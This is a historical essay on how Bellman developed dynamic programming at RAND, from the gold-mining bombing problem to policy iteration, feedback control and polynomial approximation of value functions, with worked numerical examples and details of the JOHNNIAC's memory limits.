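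The unrealistic version allowed Bellman and Lehman to use calculus on cases they could not solve before. They could now study a third choice, working both mines together. The best policy depends on whether this joint operation is less risky than extracting the same gold from the two mines separately. If it is, and B holds far more gold than A, the best policy can be to work B alone for a while and then mix working B alone with the joint operation. A simple comparison of ratios would not reveal this pattern. Bellman and Lehman suggested using the continuous solutions as approximations to the original problem, so they had not given up on solving it. But by this stage they were choosing assumptions for what they could prove with them, and their work had only a slight connection with Quade's study.

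### The numbers behind the rule

To use the rule, a planner would have needed the chance of losing a bomber at each target and the damage a successful raid would do. RAND put a lot of work into such estimates. Klein reports that in 1946 RAND contracted Bell Telephone Laboratories to calculate the chances that various bombers would avoid anti-aircraft missiles. In 1947 RAND's researchers built a machine to simulate bombing runs and a random-digit generator to supply the errors. They estimated target damage and aircraft losses for different bombers, bombs, weather conditions and enemy terrain.

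The mathematician John von Neumann estimated that calculating bombing coverage would take at least 50 million multiplications, which helped persuade RAND to build its own computer. Paxson's group used other machines instead of waiting for it, and by 1950 had calculated expected results for its 400,000 bomber configurations. Klein concludes that the probabilities and returns for Bellman's equation were "readily at hand".

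The probabilities were available, but there was little experience to test them against. American aircraft had dropped only two atomic bombs in war, and none against Soviet defences. Klein acknowledges that one might suspect the probabilities were close to subjective. RAND's machines could calculate the consequences of assumptions about missiles, navigation and weather, but calculating more configurations could not make the assumptions more accurate.

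The gold-mining rule is sensitive to these numbers because it divides by the chance of losing the bomber. In the example above, changing only that chance at A greatly changes the plan.

| Chance of losing the bomber at A | A's ratio | Successful raids on A before switching to B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 | 8 |
| 10% | 180 | 5 |
| 20% | 80 | 1 |
| 25% | 60 | 0 (start at B) |

An analyst who knew only that the risk was between 5% and 25% could not tell the Air Force which target to attack first.

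The objective was also open to dispute. In Bellman's problem, losing the machine matters only because it can extract no more gold. Losing a bomber also means losing its crew, and the equation gives their lives no separate value. Klein notes that this was a major Air Force criticism of RAND's evaluations generally, which either left out servicemen's lives or put a price on them.

Klein's history and Bellman's papers on the problem contain no sign that anyone used the rule in a bombing plan. Atomic war plans were secret, so it could have been used without appearing in these sources. But that is unlikely, because the problem was simplified, the probabilities were uncertain and the Air Force distrusted RAND's bombing studies. Klein does describe how RAND economists tried Bellman's allocation equations, as well as linear programming, to work out what uranium-235 was worth in different weapons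 projects, since it had no market price.

M. Karakul and M. Parlar later took Bellman's gold-mining cover story literally and worked out when to move delicate mining equipment from one mine to another. Klein cites their paper, which appeared in *Naval Research Logistics* and was reviewed in 2002.

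## Bellman's general theory, 1952 to 1957

While the gold-mining problem still had no general solution, Bellman was working on a theory of all problems of its kind. He published a four-page outline in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1952, the 107-page RAND report *An Introduction to the Theory of Dynamic Programming* in 1953, an address to the American Mathematical Society in 1954, and the book *Dynamic Programming* in 1957. These works are the best evidence for viewing dynamic programming as theory. Most of their equations are not tied to any particular activity, and Bellman put much of his effort into proving that they have solutions.

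### From one principle to three equations

In the 1954 address, Bellman describes a system by its state p, a list of numbers. Making decision k changes the state from p to T_k(p). The goal is to choose N decisions that maximize R, a quantity that depends on the final state. This also covers problems in which returns arrive along the way, because the state can include the total so far.

The principle of optimality is that, whatever the first decision, the rest of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state it leads to. If a better continuation existed, switching to it would improve the whole policy, which would then not have been optimal. Write f_N(p) for the best final result with N decisions left. Choosing k leaves N − 1 decisions and the state T_k(p), so

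f_N(p) = the largest value, over all k, of f_{N−1}(T_k(p)).

When chance is involved, decision k fixes only the probability P_k(p, z) of each possible next state z. The planner then has to settle for the best average result:

f_N(p) = the largest value, over all k, of the sum over z of P_k(p, z) f_{N−1}(z).

Bellman wrote an integral instead of a sum, so that z could vary continuously. The third equation is for a process that never ends. It has the same form but no subscripts, because the number of decisions left is always infinite:

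f(p) = the largest value, over all k, of the sum over z of P_k(p, z) f(z).

Bellman did not regard the principle as a theorem. In the autobiography that Dreyfus excerpts, Bellman recalls a RAND colleague, Oliver Gross, objecting that it was not rigorous. Bellman replied, "Of course not. It's not even precise." In a review of the 1957 book, collected in MacTutor's *Richard Bellman's Books*, F. G. Foster similarly complained that Bellman had not clearly stated which processes the principle applied to, and asked for examples where it failed.

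Bellman had come close to stating the condition in 1951, in a description that Klein reproduces. After any number of steps, the planner must still be optimizing by the same criterion, starting from the present state. The gold-mining planner who cares most about the first few successes meets this condition only if the state includes past successes.

### The fictitious infinite process

No real process has infinitely many stages. Bellman called such a process "fictitious" in the address, and he conceded in *Some Problems in the Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1953) that it was meaningless in any practical situation. He used it because it simplifies the mathematics. However many decisions the planner has made, infinitely many remain, so the planner does not need to keep count. There is one unknown function to find instead of a sequence of them, and the same rule applies at every stage.

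His standard example was a company with x dollars to divide between two activities. Putting y dollars into the first returns g(y) and leaves ay dollars to use again. Putting the other x − y dollars into the second returns h(x − y) and leaves b(x − y). Both a and b are between 0 and 1. In the infinite process,

f(x) = the largest value, for y from 0 to x, of g(y) + h(x − y) + f(ay + b(x − y)).

Suppose activity A returns 60 cents on each dollar and leaves 50 cents to use again, while activity B returns 40 cents and leaves 70. Since returns are proportional to the money put in, the company loses nothing by putting everything into one activity at each stage. Bellman proved that this all-or-nothing rule holds whenever each extra dollar in an activity returns at least as much as the one before. The table shows what the company can earn from 100 dollars, depending on which activity it puts the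 money into first.

| Stages left | A first | B first | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.00 | 40.00 | 60.00 |
| 2 | 90.00 | 82.00 | 90.00 |
| 3 | 105.00 | 103.00 | 105.00 |
| 4 | 112.50 | 113.50 | 113.50 |
| 5 | 116.75 | 119.45 | 119.45 |
| 10 | 125.00 | 131.00 | 131.00 |
| Infinitely many | 126.67 | 133.33 | 133.33 |

With four stages left, for example, B returns 40 dollars now and leaves 70, which will earn another 73.50 over the last three stages. The company should use B until three stages remain and then switch to A. In the infinite process, it should always use B. Assuming that the process is infinite is useful when it is long but misleading when it is short. By always using B, the company would earn 129.57 over ten stages, about 1% less than the best total, but only 68 instead of 90 over two stages.

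Bellman also proved a version for activities with diminishing returns. As the number of remaining stages grows, the company should put more money into whichever activity leaves more of it for later stages. In his autobiography, he says he was shocked to find how strongly the best use of resources depended on the amount available and the time left, though he supposed this would surprise only someone who knew no economics.

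### Proving that a solution exists

The infinite process has no last stage to work back from, so the unknown function f appears on both sides of its equation. The equation might have no solution, or it might have several, in which case solving it would not necessarily solve the company's problem.

Bellman dealt with this by successive approximation, which means putting a guess for f into the right-hand side, calculating the left-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. The last column of the table uses a first guess of zero. The totals approach 133.33, and the gap shrinks from 73.33 to 43.33, 28.33, 19.83 and 13.88. A first guess of 500 dollars, which is far too high, also works. It gives 390, 313, 259.10 and 221.37, and each gap from 133.33 is 70% of the one before.

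The gaps shrink because the company never has more than 70 cents of each dollar left after a stage. For any decision, two guesses about the future give the same immediate return and differ only in the value of what is left. If the guesses differ by at most a certain amount per dollar, the next two approximations differ by at most 70% of that amount. After twenty rounds, less than a thousandth of the original difference remains.

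Bellman's proof applies the same idea to curved returns. If c is the larger of a and b, two solutions can differ at x by no more than their greatest difference between 0 and cx. Repeating the argument shrinks the range to c²x, then c³x, and so on towards zero. Both solutions are continuous at zero and equal zero there, so they are the same everywhere. The same shrinking range shows that the approximations converge to a continuous function, provided the returns from smaller and smaller sums of money add up to a finite total. Continuity then guarantees that some division of the money achieves the maximum.

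Bellman recalled that he had not been enthusiastic about this part of the work, but was delighted to find that "a simple argument could handle most equations". This part is hard to see as advice to an organization, because a manager with ten stages to plan can start at the tenth and work backwards without any theorem about infinite processes.

### Improving a policy instead of a value

Successive approximation can also begin with a policy. *Computational Problems in the Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1953) recommended this as a way to use the insight people had gained from experience. A manager may have no idea what an infinite stream of investments is worth, but will usually have some rule for investing.

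Suppose the company has always used A. On 100 dollars, A earns 60, then 30, then 15 and so on, for a total of 120. The company can now compare first choices, assuming it uses A from then on. Starting with A earns 120, while starting with B earns 40 from B plus 84 from A, or 124, so B is the better first choice.

This procedure never lowers the total. Let f_0 be the total from the guessed policy, and let f_1 be the total from making the best first decision and then following the guessed policy. The guessed policy's own first decision is one of the available choices, so f_1 can't be less than f_0. Now let f_2 be the total from making the best first decision when f_1 gives the value of what is left. Because f_1 is at least as large as f_0 everywhere, every decision is worth at least as much as in the previous round, so f_2 can't be less than f_1. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

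A guessed value function has no such guarantee. The guess of 500 dollars was higher than any policy could earn, so the approximations had to fall. In the address, Bellman called approximation in policy space simpler, more natural, and more practical in applications. He also proposed solving a simple model mainly to get a policy that could serve as the first guess for a more complicated and realistic model.

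Bellman gave one worked example in which the return curves had points of inflection. The best total return changed smoothly with the amount of money, but the optimal policy for dividing the money changed abruptly. He thought that some smoother policy would probably earn almost as much, though he had not checked.

### Markov decision processes

A machine that wears out does not leave the planner with less and less to allocate, so its total return can grow without limit. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian decision process*, studied how the best total behaves in such cases as the number of stages increases. The problem came from a paper on replacing industrial equipment by Stuart Dreyfus, then at RAND. In a Markov decision process, the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. If b_i(q) is the immediate return from action q in state i, and a_ij(q) is the chance that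 state j comes next, then

f_N(i) = the largest value, over all q, of b_i(q) + the sum over j of a_ij(q) f_{N−1}(j).

A made-up example needs only two states, good and worn.

| State of machine | Action | Earnings this week | Chance of a good machine next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run it hard | 10 | 50% |
| Good | Run it gently | 8 | 80% |
| Worn | Keep running it | 5 | 0% |
| Worn | Overhaul it | 1 | 100% |

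If the machine starts out good, the best totals for one to five weeks are 10, 17.5, 24.25, 31.4 and 38.3. The increase with each added week soon settles close to 7, the best long-run average per week.

In *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960), Ronald Howard gave a way to find that average without calculating the sequence. His method, policy iteration, alternates between working out exactly what a policy is worth and improving it. In the example, a policy has a long-run average, g, and an advantage, d, which is how much more the owner will eventually earn by starting with a good machine instead of a worn one. They satisfy two equations:

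g + d = earnings in the good state + (chance of a good machine next week) × d, and

g = earnings in the worn state + (chance of a good machine next week) × d.

Suppose the owner runs a good machine hard and never overhauls a worn one. The machine wears out and stays worn, so g is 5. The first equation becomes 5 + d = 10 + 0.5d, so d is 10. The owner can score each action as its earnings plus 10 times the chance that the machine will be good next week. For a good machine, running gently scores 16 and running hard scores 15; for a worn one, overhauling scores 11 and not overhauling scores 5. The owner switches to the better action in each state, solves the equations again for the new policy, and repeats.

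| Policy | Average, g | Advantage, d | Good machine: hard or gentle | Worn machine: keep or overhaul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, keep | 5.00 | 10.00 | 15.00 or 16.00 | 5.00 or 11.00 |
| Gentle, overhaul | 6.83 | 5.83 | 12.92 or 12.67 | 5.00 or 6.83 |
| Hard, overhaul | 7.00 | 6.00 | 13.00 or 12.80 | 5.00 or 7.00 |

The third policy already uses the action with the higher score in each state, so it is optimal. Running the machine gently was worthwhile only if the owner never overhauled it when it was worn.

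Average weekly earnings can't fall from one policy to the next. Under the new policy, each week's earnings plus the expected change in the machine's advantage are at least the old average. Over a long period the changes in advantage nearly cancel, because the machine only moves back and forth between good and worn. The earnings alone must therefore average at least as much as before. Since there are finitely many policies, the improvements eventually stop.

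Howard's method evaluates each new policy in full, while the one in Bellman's address does this only for the first policy. For the company that had always used A, Bellman's approximations rise from 120 to 124, then 126.80, and continue towards 133.33. Howard's method evaluates "always use B" as soon as B looks better, and reaches 133.33 in one step.

### A new route to the calculus of variations

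The calculus of variations is a much older branch of mathematics for finding the best curve, such as the best path for a moving object. Bellman treated it as a decision process in which somebody chooses a direction at every instant.

Suppose a quantity x starts at c and changes at the rate G(x, y), where y is under the planner's control. The process earns F(x, y) per unit of time and lasts for a time T. Let f(c, T) be the best total. If the planner holds y at the value v for a short time S, the process earns about F(c, v)S and x moves to about c + G(c, v)S. The principle of optimality then gives

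f(c, T + S) ≈ the largest value, over v, of F(c, v)S + f(c + G(c, v)S, T).

Subtracting f(c, T) from both sides, dividing by S and letting S shrink to zero gives a partial differential equation,

f_T = the largest value, over v, of F(c, v) + G(c, v)f_c,

where the subscripts T and c denote the rates at which f changes with each of them.

The classical method instead uses the Euler equation, which the best curve must satisfy at every moment. It is easiest to recover when the planner controls the speed of x directly, so that G = v. At the best speed, a small change in v makes no difference, so F_v + f_c = 0. Differentiating the partial differential equation with respect to c gives f_cT = F_c + v f_cc. Along the best path, x changes at the rate v while the time left runs down, so f_c changes at the rate v f_cc − f_cT, which equals −F_c. Since f_c is also −F_v, it follows that

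dF_v/dt = F_x,

which is the Euler equation. Bellman derived it for a general G, but said that he was proceeding formally, taking for granted that the maximum exists and the derivatives behave well.

The two methods give the same path, but the Euler equation gives it as a timetable, while Bellman's equation gives a rule for every position and time. Suppose a cart starts 10 metres from a mark and runs for one minute, and the aim is to minimise a total penalty. The penalty per minute is the square of the cart's distance from the mark plus the square of its speed. Under the timetable, the cart sets off towards the mark at 7.6 metres a minute, and after half a minute it should be 7.3 metres away and moving at 3.4 metres a minute. Under Bellman's rule, its speed with half a minute left should be 0.46 times its distance. If a gust of wind has left the cart 9 metres away by then, the rule gives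 the right speed, 4.2, while the timetable still gives 3.4.

Engineers call this feedback control. Bellman had developed dynamic programming for decisions under uncertainty and had not planned to use it for deterministic control. In his autobiography, he says he should have seen the connection several years earlier. His equation also works when y is limited, for example by a maximum speed, because the planner takes the largest value attainable at the allowed speeds. The classical argument requires varying y in both directions, which is impossible once y reaches a limit.

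Bellman extended the method to problems in which nobody makes a decision, which is one of the clearest signs that he was interested in the equations themselves. The address applies it to finding the values of λ for which u″ + λ²φ(t)u = 0 has a nonzero solution that vanishes at both ends of an interval. The equation describes, for example, the notes of a string of uneven thickness.

### What the planner must already know

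These equations rest on much the same assumptions that Bellman later listed for control theory: the planner can observe the state, has a stated objective, and knows what each decision does to the state, or at least the probability of each result.

Bellman's theory does not always require the planner to observe the state. In the preface to his 1957 book, which MacTutor reproduces, Bellman allows the state to consist of probability distributions instead of definite quantities. David Blackwell's review of the 1953 report gives the example of a particle that is in state 0 or state 1 and must be brought to state 0 as quickly as possible. At each step the planner can either treat the particle, which multiplies the chance that it is in state 1 by a fixed fraction, or observe it, which reveals its state. Suppose the fraction is 0.6, the particle is known to start in state 1, and the job ends when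 an observation finds it in state 0. Observing after every treatment takes five steps on average, while observing after every second treatment takes about 4.7. The planner therefore needs to know the fraction, but not always the particle's state. Bellman's later work on adaptive control dealt with problems in which such numbers are unknown.

Bellman favoured the expected total return as the objective partly for convenience. It lets the planner ignore the returns already collected, so the state needs fewer variables. That is a good mathematical reason for using an average, but it does not show that an air force or a hospital should care only about averages.

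### The uses Bellman had in mind

The same address that discusses the infinite process and the string opens with practical examples. Bellman lists planning production lines, scheduling patients at a clinic, investing a university's money, replacing factory machinery, training workers, and managing the stocks of department stores and military establishments. He adds that these are problems of the future as well as the present. He hoped the theory would help with them, but he does not name anyone who had used it that way.

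Bellman's argument against comparing whole sequences of decisions was also practical. He called the comparison virtually impossible when chance is involved. Suppose a process has ten stages, with two choices at each stage and two possible outcomes of each choice. A complete plan must give a decision for every possible series of earlier outcomes, so each plan contains 1,023 decisions and there are 2^1023 possible plans, a number with 308 digits. If the system has only fifty states, the functional equation can be used to find the best policy by evaluating at most 1,000 combinations of stage, state and choice.

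Reviewers of the 1957 book noted both its theory and its applications. Preston Hammer wrote in *Science* that the book developed mathematics in response to problems from business, military and political life, and was not primarily about mathematics. The statistician Jack Kiefer, who had worked on the inventory problem, described it as a collection of methods, existence and uniqueness theorems, and examples. The table of contents supports both descriptions, with a chapter of existence and uniqueness theorems followed by one on inventories and two on production bottlenecks. The book ends with an index of applications as well as the usual index of names and subjects.

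Kiefer also observed that the functional equations were easy to write down and that the real problem was solving them. Foster thought that neat formulas were possible only under "excessively simplified conditions". Bellman had already accepted that a theory meant for application needed more than formulas, writing in the 1953 paper on computation that it "stands or falls upon its ability to produce numbers".

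## From equations to numbers, 1953 to 1962

Bellman set this standard in August 1953, in a paper that proposes many methods of computation but reports few numerical results. The computed example is the one in which the best total changed smoothly while the best division of the money jumped. Its return curves start slowly, rise steeply and then level off. In the case Bellman plotted, 5 units in the first activity return 0.14, 10 units return 0.37 and 50 units return 0.82. The first activity leaves 80% of the money for later stages, and the second leaves 90%. He plotted the best totals for one stage, two stages and the infinite process, so he had numerical solutions by the summer of 1953. The paper does not name a machine. Because the state is a single sum of money, a patient person with a desk calculator could have done the work.

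Much of the labour in such a calculation lies in searching for the best division of every possible sum. Bellman (1954), in *On the Computational Solution of Some Functional Equations*, proposed a way to avoid the search. At the best division, moving one more dollar from one activity to the other gains nothing. If y dollars go to the first activity and x − y to the second, and a prime denotes the slope of a curve, then

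g′(y) + a f′(money left) = h′(x − y) + b f′(money left).

Either side is also the value of one more dollar at the start, which is the slope f′(x) for the next round. The planner therefore needs only a table of slopes, much like Massé's table for the value of one more unit of water. If the table is right for sums up to 80 dollars, and no more than 80% of the money is ever left over, the next table is right up to 100 dollars. The rule fails when the best choice is to put everything into one activity, so Bellman suggested adding a small artificial return that always makes some division worthwhile. He reported no calculation in the memorandum.

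### Why control problems needed numbers

Bellman turned to computing partly out of frustration with formulas. With Irving Glicksberg and Oliver Gross, he had been using the calculus of variations on problems in economics and control. In the autobiography that Dreyfus excerpts, Bellman recalls studying dozens of these problems and filling hundreds of pages. Each problem required its own ingenuity, and he complained that there was "no stability" because changing one small feature altered the whole structure of the solution.

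The trouble came from constraints, such as limits on force or speed, which were essential to the practical problem. Suppose a cart stands 100 metres from a mark and must stop there as soon as possible. Its engine and brakes can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second each second. The best plan is to accelerate for 10 seconds and then brake for 10 seconds, both as hard as possible, which engineers call bang-bang control. With a speed limit of 8 metres per second, the cart should accelerate for 8 seconds, coast for 4.5 and brake for 8. The journey takes only half a second longer, but the solution has a new phase, and the mathematician has to find where it begins and ends. A limit on fuel would change the pattern again.

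Klein describes a second difficulty with the classical method. The Euler equation determines how a path continues, but a problem often fixes conditions at both ends. The solver has to guess the missing conditions at the start, trace the path, see how far it misses, and guess again. With several variables, the solver must get several guesses right at once. Dynamic programming needs no guesses, and constraints shorten its calculations. In a table of best times for every distance and speed, the speed limit removes the entries above 8 metres per second.

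Bellman had grown up scorning numerical work, but by about 1954 he was ready to take it seriously, and digital computers were becoming available. In *Dynamic programming and the computational solution of feedback design control problems* (1957), Bellman reduced some control problems to sequences of functions of one variable and others to functions of two.

### Filling in the table

One small control problem can show the whole numerical procedure. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, used it to test a new method. A controller wants to keep a quantity u close to zero. Left alone, u changes to 2u − u² at each step, so 0.1 grows to 0.19 and then to 0.34. The controller can add any amount v at each step, as long as u stays between −1 and 1. The penalty at each step is the square of the error plus the square of the correction, if both matter equally.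 Write f_N(c) for the lowest total penalty when u starts at c and N steps count. Then

f_1(c) = c², and

f_N(c) = the smallest value, over v, of c² + v² + f_{N−1}(2c − c² + v).

Algebra works for two steps. The controller should cancel half the drift, which gives f_2(c) = 3c² − 2c³ + c⁴/2. But this formula changes when c is below about −0.73, because the remaining half of the drift would then carry u past −1. With three steps, finding the best v already means solving a cubic equation for every c.

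The numerical procedure needs no formula. The programmer first chooses a grid of values for c, for example from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and fills the first table with their squares. The machine then tries a range of corrections for each grid value. A quantity at 0.5 drifts to 0.75, so a correction of −0.4 brings it to 0.35. The table has no entry for 0.35, so the machine interpolates halfway between the entries for 0.3 and 0.4, which are 0.09 and 0.16, and gets 0.125. The total penalty is 0.25 for the present error, 0.16 for the correction and 0.125 for the future, or 0.535. Corrections of −0.3 and −0.5 give higher totals, 0.545 and 0.565, so the machine enters 0.535 in the new table and −0.4 in the policy. The exact answer is 0.531, with a correction of −0.375.

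When the new table is complete, the machine uses it to calculate the next one and can discard the old one. It can also print the policy or punch it on cards rather than keep it in memory, because later calculations don't use it. At the end, the controller has a correction for every grid value and every number of steps remaining.

A finer grid reduces the interpolation error. For the first table, the error is at most 0.0025 with points 0.1 apart, and a hundred times smaller with points 0.01 apart. With one variable, the finer grid takes little extra memory, because the machine stores only 201 values instead of 21.

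### RAND's computer and the cost of another variable

RAND's researchers could write programs for the JOHNNIAC in 1953, according to Klein, but George Dantzig, who developed linear programming for the Air Force, could not fully rely on computers for large problems until 1955. The JOHNNIAC passed its acceptance test in March 1954, seven months after Bellman's paper on computation. According to *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems*, compiled in the mid-1950s, the machine took 15 microseconds for an addition and 500 for an average multiplication, and ran for about 15 hours between errors. It worked only with numbers smaller than one, so programmers had to rescale every quantity in a problem.

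JOHNNIAC's first memory held 256 numbers, or "words", in forty vacuum tubes, one of which is now the Computer History Museum's *Johnniac Selectron Tube*. The program shared this memory with the data, and each word could hold two instructions. A problem with one state variable and 100 grid points needs an old table and a new one, each of 100 words, which would have left room for 112 instructions. RAND shut the machine down from August 1954 to February 1955 to install a magnetic memory of 4,096 words. A rotating drum held another 12,000 words, but finding one of them took about 18 milliseconds, over a thousand times as long as in the main memory.

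From these figures we can roughly estimate how much computing time dynamic programming would have taken. Suppose there are 100 grid points for each state variable, 100 decisions in each state, and ten stages. Suppose trying one decision takes two multiplications and around twenty shorter operations, or about 1.5 milliseconds.

| State variables | Entries in each table | Words for old and new tables | Decisions tried per stage | Time for ten stages |
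|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 10,000 | 2.5 minutes |
| 2 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1 million | 4 hours |
| 3 | 1 million | 2 million | 100 million | 17 days |

The times for two and three variables are too low, because interpolating between points on a plane or in a solid takes more arithmetic. Memory was still the more serious limit. RAND might have spared the machine for 17 days for a very important problem, but the machine had no room for two million numbers. Even the tables for two variables were too big for the main memory and the drum combined. A programmer could make them fit by using a coarser grid or packing two short numbers into each word, but looking up just one number on the drum for each decision would have added five hours to every stage.

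Bellman and Dreyfus reached a similar judgement about the computers of the late 1950s. They considered the method extremely efficient for one state variable and feasible for two, but a routine calculation with three or more ran out of fast memory.

Bellman called this exponential growth the *curse of dimensionality*. Dynamic programming had removed the exponential growth that comes with more stages, since each extra stage adds only one more table of the same size. But each extra state variable multiplies the size of every table by 100. If the available decisions stay the same, doubling the number of grid points for each variable doubles the work with one state variable and multiplies it by eight with three.

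### Steel and cars

In *Computational Aspects of Dynamic Programming*, Dreyfus (1957) set out to identify the difficulties common to all dynamic programming calculations. He and Bellman then worked through individual problems, looking for features that would make each one smaller.

Bellman and Dreyfus (1958), in *On the Computational Solution of Dynamic Programming Processes*, computed a fifteen-stage plan for two industries, steel and cars. The aim is to put as much steel as possible into cars over the whole period. The state consists of the stock of steel and the capacity of the steel mills. The mills turn each unit of steel into two, up to their capacity, and each unit spent on expanding them adds 0.4 to that capacity. At each stage, the planner can put at most a fifth of the stock into cars.

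An ordinary grid would need an entry for every combination of stock and capacity. It would also have to keep expanding, because the stock can double from one stage to the next. Bellman and Dreyfus avoided both problems by using the fact that everything in the model is proportional. Doubling the stock and the capacity doubles the best total, so the machine needs to consider only the ratio between them. If f(s, m) is the best total with s units of steel and m of capacity, then

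f(s, m) = s × f(1, m/s).

When m is larger than s, the machine can use m × f(s/m, 1) instead, so the ratio always lies between 0 and 1. With 100 points, this replaces 10,000 entries with two lists of 100. Proportionality also means that the best division of the steel is always at a corner of the permitted range, so the machine only has to try five corners rather than every division.

With one unit of steel and one of capacity at the start, the best policy makes no cars for the first seven stages. From the eighth stage on, it puts the maximum, a fifth of the steel, into cars.

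| Stage | Steel in stock | Mill capacity | Steel put into cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.80 | 1.64 | 0 |
| 8 | 6.46 | 4.00 | 1.29 |
| 12 | 12.00 | 6.95 | 2.40 |
| 15 | 18.51 | 10.68 | 3.70 |

The total over all fifteen stages is 18.853. The computer produced the policy and the total, and somebody then traced the growth of the two industries by hand. The published path has a small error in the mill capacity at the fifth stage. The table corrects this error, and the corrected path gives exactly the computer's total.

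Bellman and Dreyfus also tested how much a wrong first decision would reduce the total. Putting a fifth of the steel into cars at the first stage, and acting optimally from then on, reduces it by 8%. Putting a fifth into cars at every stage, and using the rest to keep the mills busy and expand them, gives a total of 14.3, 24% less than the best total.

Linear programming could also solve this problem. For thirty stages, Bellman and Dreyfus counted 90 unknowns and 120 constraints, which they thought sizable but not formidable. But each new combination of starting stock and capacity would need a separate calculation, while the dynamic programming table covered them all.

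### The fastest climb

A problem with two state variables can sometimes fit into a small memory even if its quantities are not proportional. In *Application of Dynamic Programming to the Airplane Minimum Time-to-Climb Problem*, Cartaino and Dreyfus considered a pilot who wants to reach a given altitude and speed as quickly as possible and has to decide when to climb and when to accelerate. The two state variables are the aircraft's current altitude and speed.

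A made-up example with three altitudes and three speeds shows how the calculation could work. The aircraft starts near the ground at 150 metres per second and must reach 10 kilometres at 300 metres per second. The following table gives the time in seconds for each possible step.

| Altitude | Accelerate from 150 to 225 | Accelerate from 225 to 300 | Climb 5 km at 150 | Climb 5 km at 225 | Climb 5 km at 300 |
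|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 30 | 60 | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| 5 km | 25 | 40 | 140 | 110 | 80 |
| 10 km | 50 | 90 | | | |

Working backwards from the target gives the shortest remaining time from each state.

| Altitude | At 150 m/s | At 225 m/s | At 300 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 140 (accelerate) | 90 (accelerate) | 0 |
| 5 km | 145 (accelerate) | 120 (accelerate) | 80 (climb) |
| Ground | 220 (accelerate) | 190 (climb) | 140 (climb) |

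The pilot should accelerate to 225, climb to 5 kilometres, accelerate to 300 and then finish the climb. This takes 220 seconds in total, compared with 230 for gaining all the speed first and 380 for gaining all the height first.

Each entry depends only on the entry above it and the entry to its right. With 100 altitudes and 100 speeds, a computer could therefore calculate one row at a time, keeping only 100 numbers in memory and printing the policy or punching it onto cards as it went. It would also do little arithmetic, because it would compare only two choices in each state. But if the pilot could gain speed by diving, an entry might also depend on the row below, and this order of calculation would no longer work.

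### Turning a limit into a price

Sometimes the second state variable comes from a second limit. The tenth part of RAND's *On the computational solution of dynamic-programming processes* calculated which "flyaway kit", a set of spare parts carried by aircraft, would have the lowest expected cost of shortages within limits on weight and size. The planner considers the parts one at a time and must know how much weight and space remain, so there are two state variables.

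Bellman had published a remedy in 1956, based on the much older Lagrange multiplier. The planner drops the limit on volume and instead applies a penalty for each unit of volume used. For example, a kit might hold at most 4 units of weight and 4 of volume, with four parts to choose from.

| Part | Weight | Volume | Shortage cost saved | Saving after a charge of 10 per unit of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
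| A | 2 | 3 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 30 | 20 |

If volume is free, the best kit within the weight limit contains A, C and D. It saves 130 but takes up 6 units of volume, which is over the limit of 4. With a charge of 10 per unit of volume, the best kit contains B, C and D. It takes up exactly 4 units and saves 120 before the charge, or 80 after it. No other kit within both limits can save more, because its charge would be at most 40 and its saving after the charge at most 80, which add up to at most 120.

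The planner has to try several prices to find one that works, but each trial is a problem with only one state variable. On the earlier estimates, ten trials with 100 grid points would take 25 minutes on the JOHNNIAC instead of four hours, and the tables would need 200 words instead of 20,000. The method is less reliable when parts come only in whole units. A small change in the price can then switch the best kit from one that is too large to one that leaves space unused, and the planner can miss a better kit of intermediate size whatever prices are tried.

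Bellman's *Combinatorial Processes and Dynamic Programming* included another problem of this type, the reliability of a device with several components. The device works only if every component does, and the designer can add duplicates in case some fail. Suppose one component works 80% of the time and another 90%, and there is money for one duplicate. Duplicating the weaker component raises the device's reliability from 72% to 86.4%, compared with 79.2% for the stronger one. With many components, the designer can consider them one at a time, treating the money left as the state and multiplying probabilities instead of adding returns. A limit on weight would add a second state variable, which a price on weight could again remove.

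Bellman and Dreyfus collected problems like these in *Applied Dynamic Programming* (1962), which has flow charts and numerical results alongside the equations. Klein points out that the book's dust cover reflects several of the concerns behind the work: fast computation, the allocation of nuclear bombs and the control of spacecraft.

### Storing a formula instead of a table

Prices can replace limits on total weight or money, but an aircraft's altitude and speed are part of its physical state, so the calculation usually has to keep track of them. For problems like this, Bellman and Dreyfus proposed storing the value function as a formula. They described this as trading "additional computing time, which is expensive, for additional memory capacity, which does not exist".

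For the two-step control problem, the formula 3c² − 2c³ + c⁴/2 gives the exact answer over most of the range. Its three coefficients can replace a long table of values there. The value functions for more steps are not exactly polynomials, but a polynomial may approximate them closely.

Bellman and Dreyfus built their approximation from Legendre polynomials, a standard family that begins with 1, c and (3c² − 1)/2. This let them find each coefficient separately, by integrating the value function multiplied by the corresponding polynomial. Gaussian quadrature can calculate such integrals from the values at a few chosen points, which avoids the need for a complete table of the value function. For example, adding a polynomial's values at −0.577 and 0.577 gives its exact integral from −1 to 1 if its degree is at most three. With S points and suitable weights, the result is exact up to degree 2S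 − 1.

The machine therefore finds the best decision only at these special points. It uses the previous polynomial to estimate the future penalty after each decision. It then converts the new values into coefficients, which are all it needs to keep for the next stage. The following table compares the numbers it must store at each stage.

| State variables | Grid with 100 points each | Polynomial of degree 5 | Polynomial of degree 10 |
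|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 21 | 66 |
| 3 | 1 million | 56 | 286 |
| 4 | 100 million | 126 | 1,001 |
| 5 | 10 billion | 252 | 3,003 |

The original has 55 where the table above has 66, apparently through a mistake in counting the coefficients. Either way, even the largest polynomial here would fit in the JOHNNIAC's main memory, though the program would also need some of the space.

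Bellman and Dreyfus tested the method by solving the control problem for six steps, once with an ordinary grid and once with polynomials and 14 special points.

| Starting value | Penalty from grid | Penalty from polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.77 | 1.782 |
| 0.8 | 1.36 | 1.370 |
| 0.2 | 0.145 | 0.153 |
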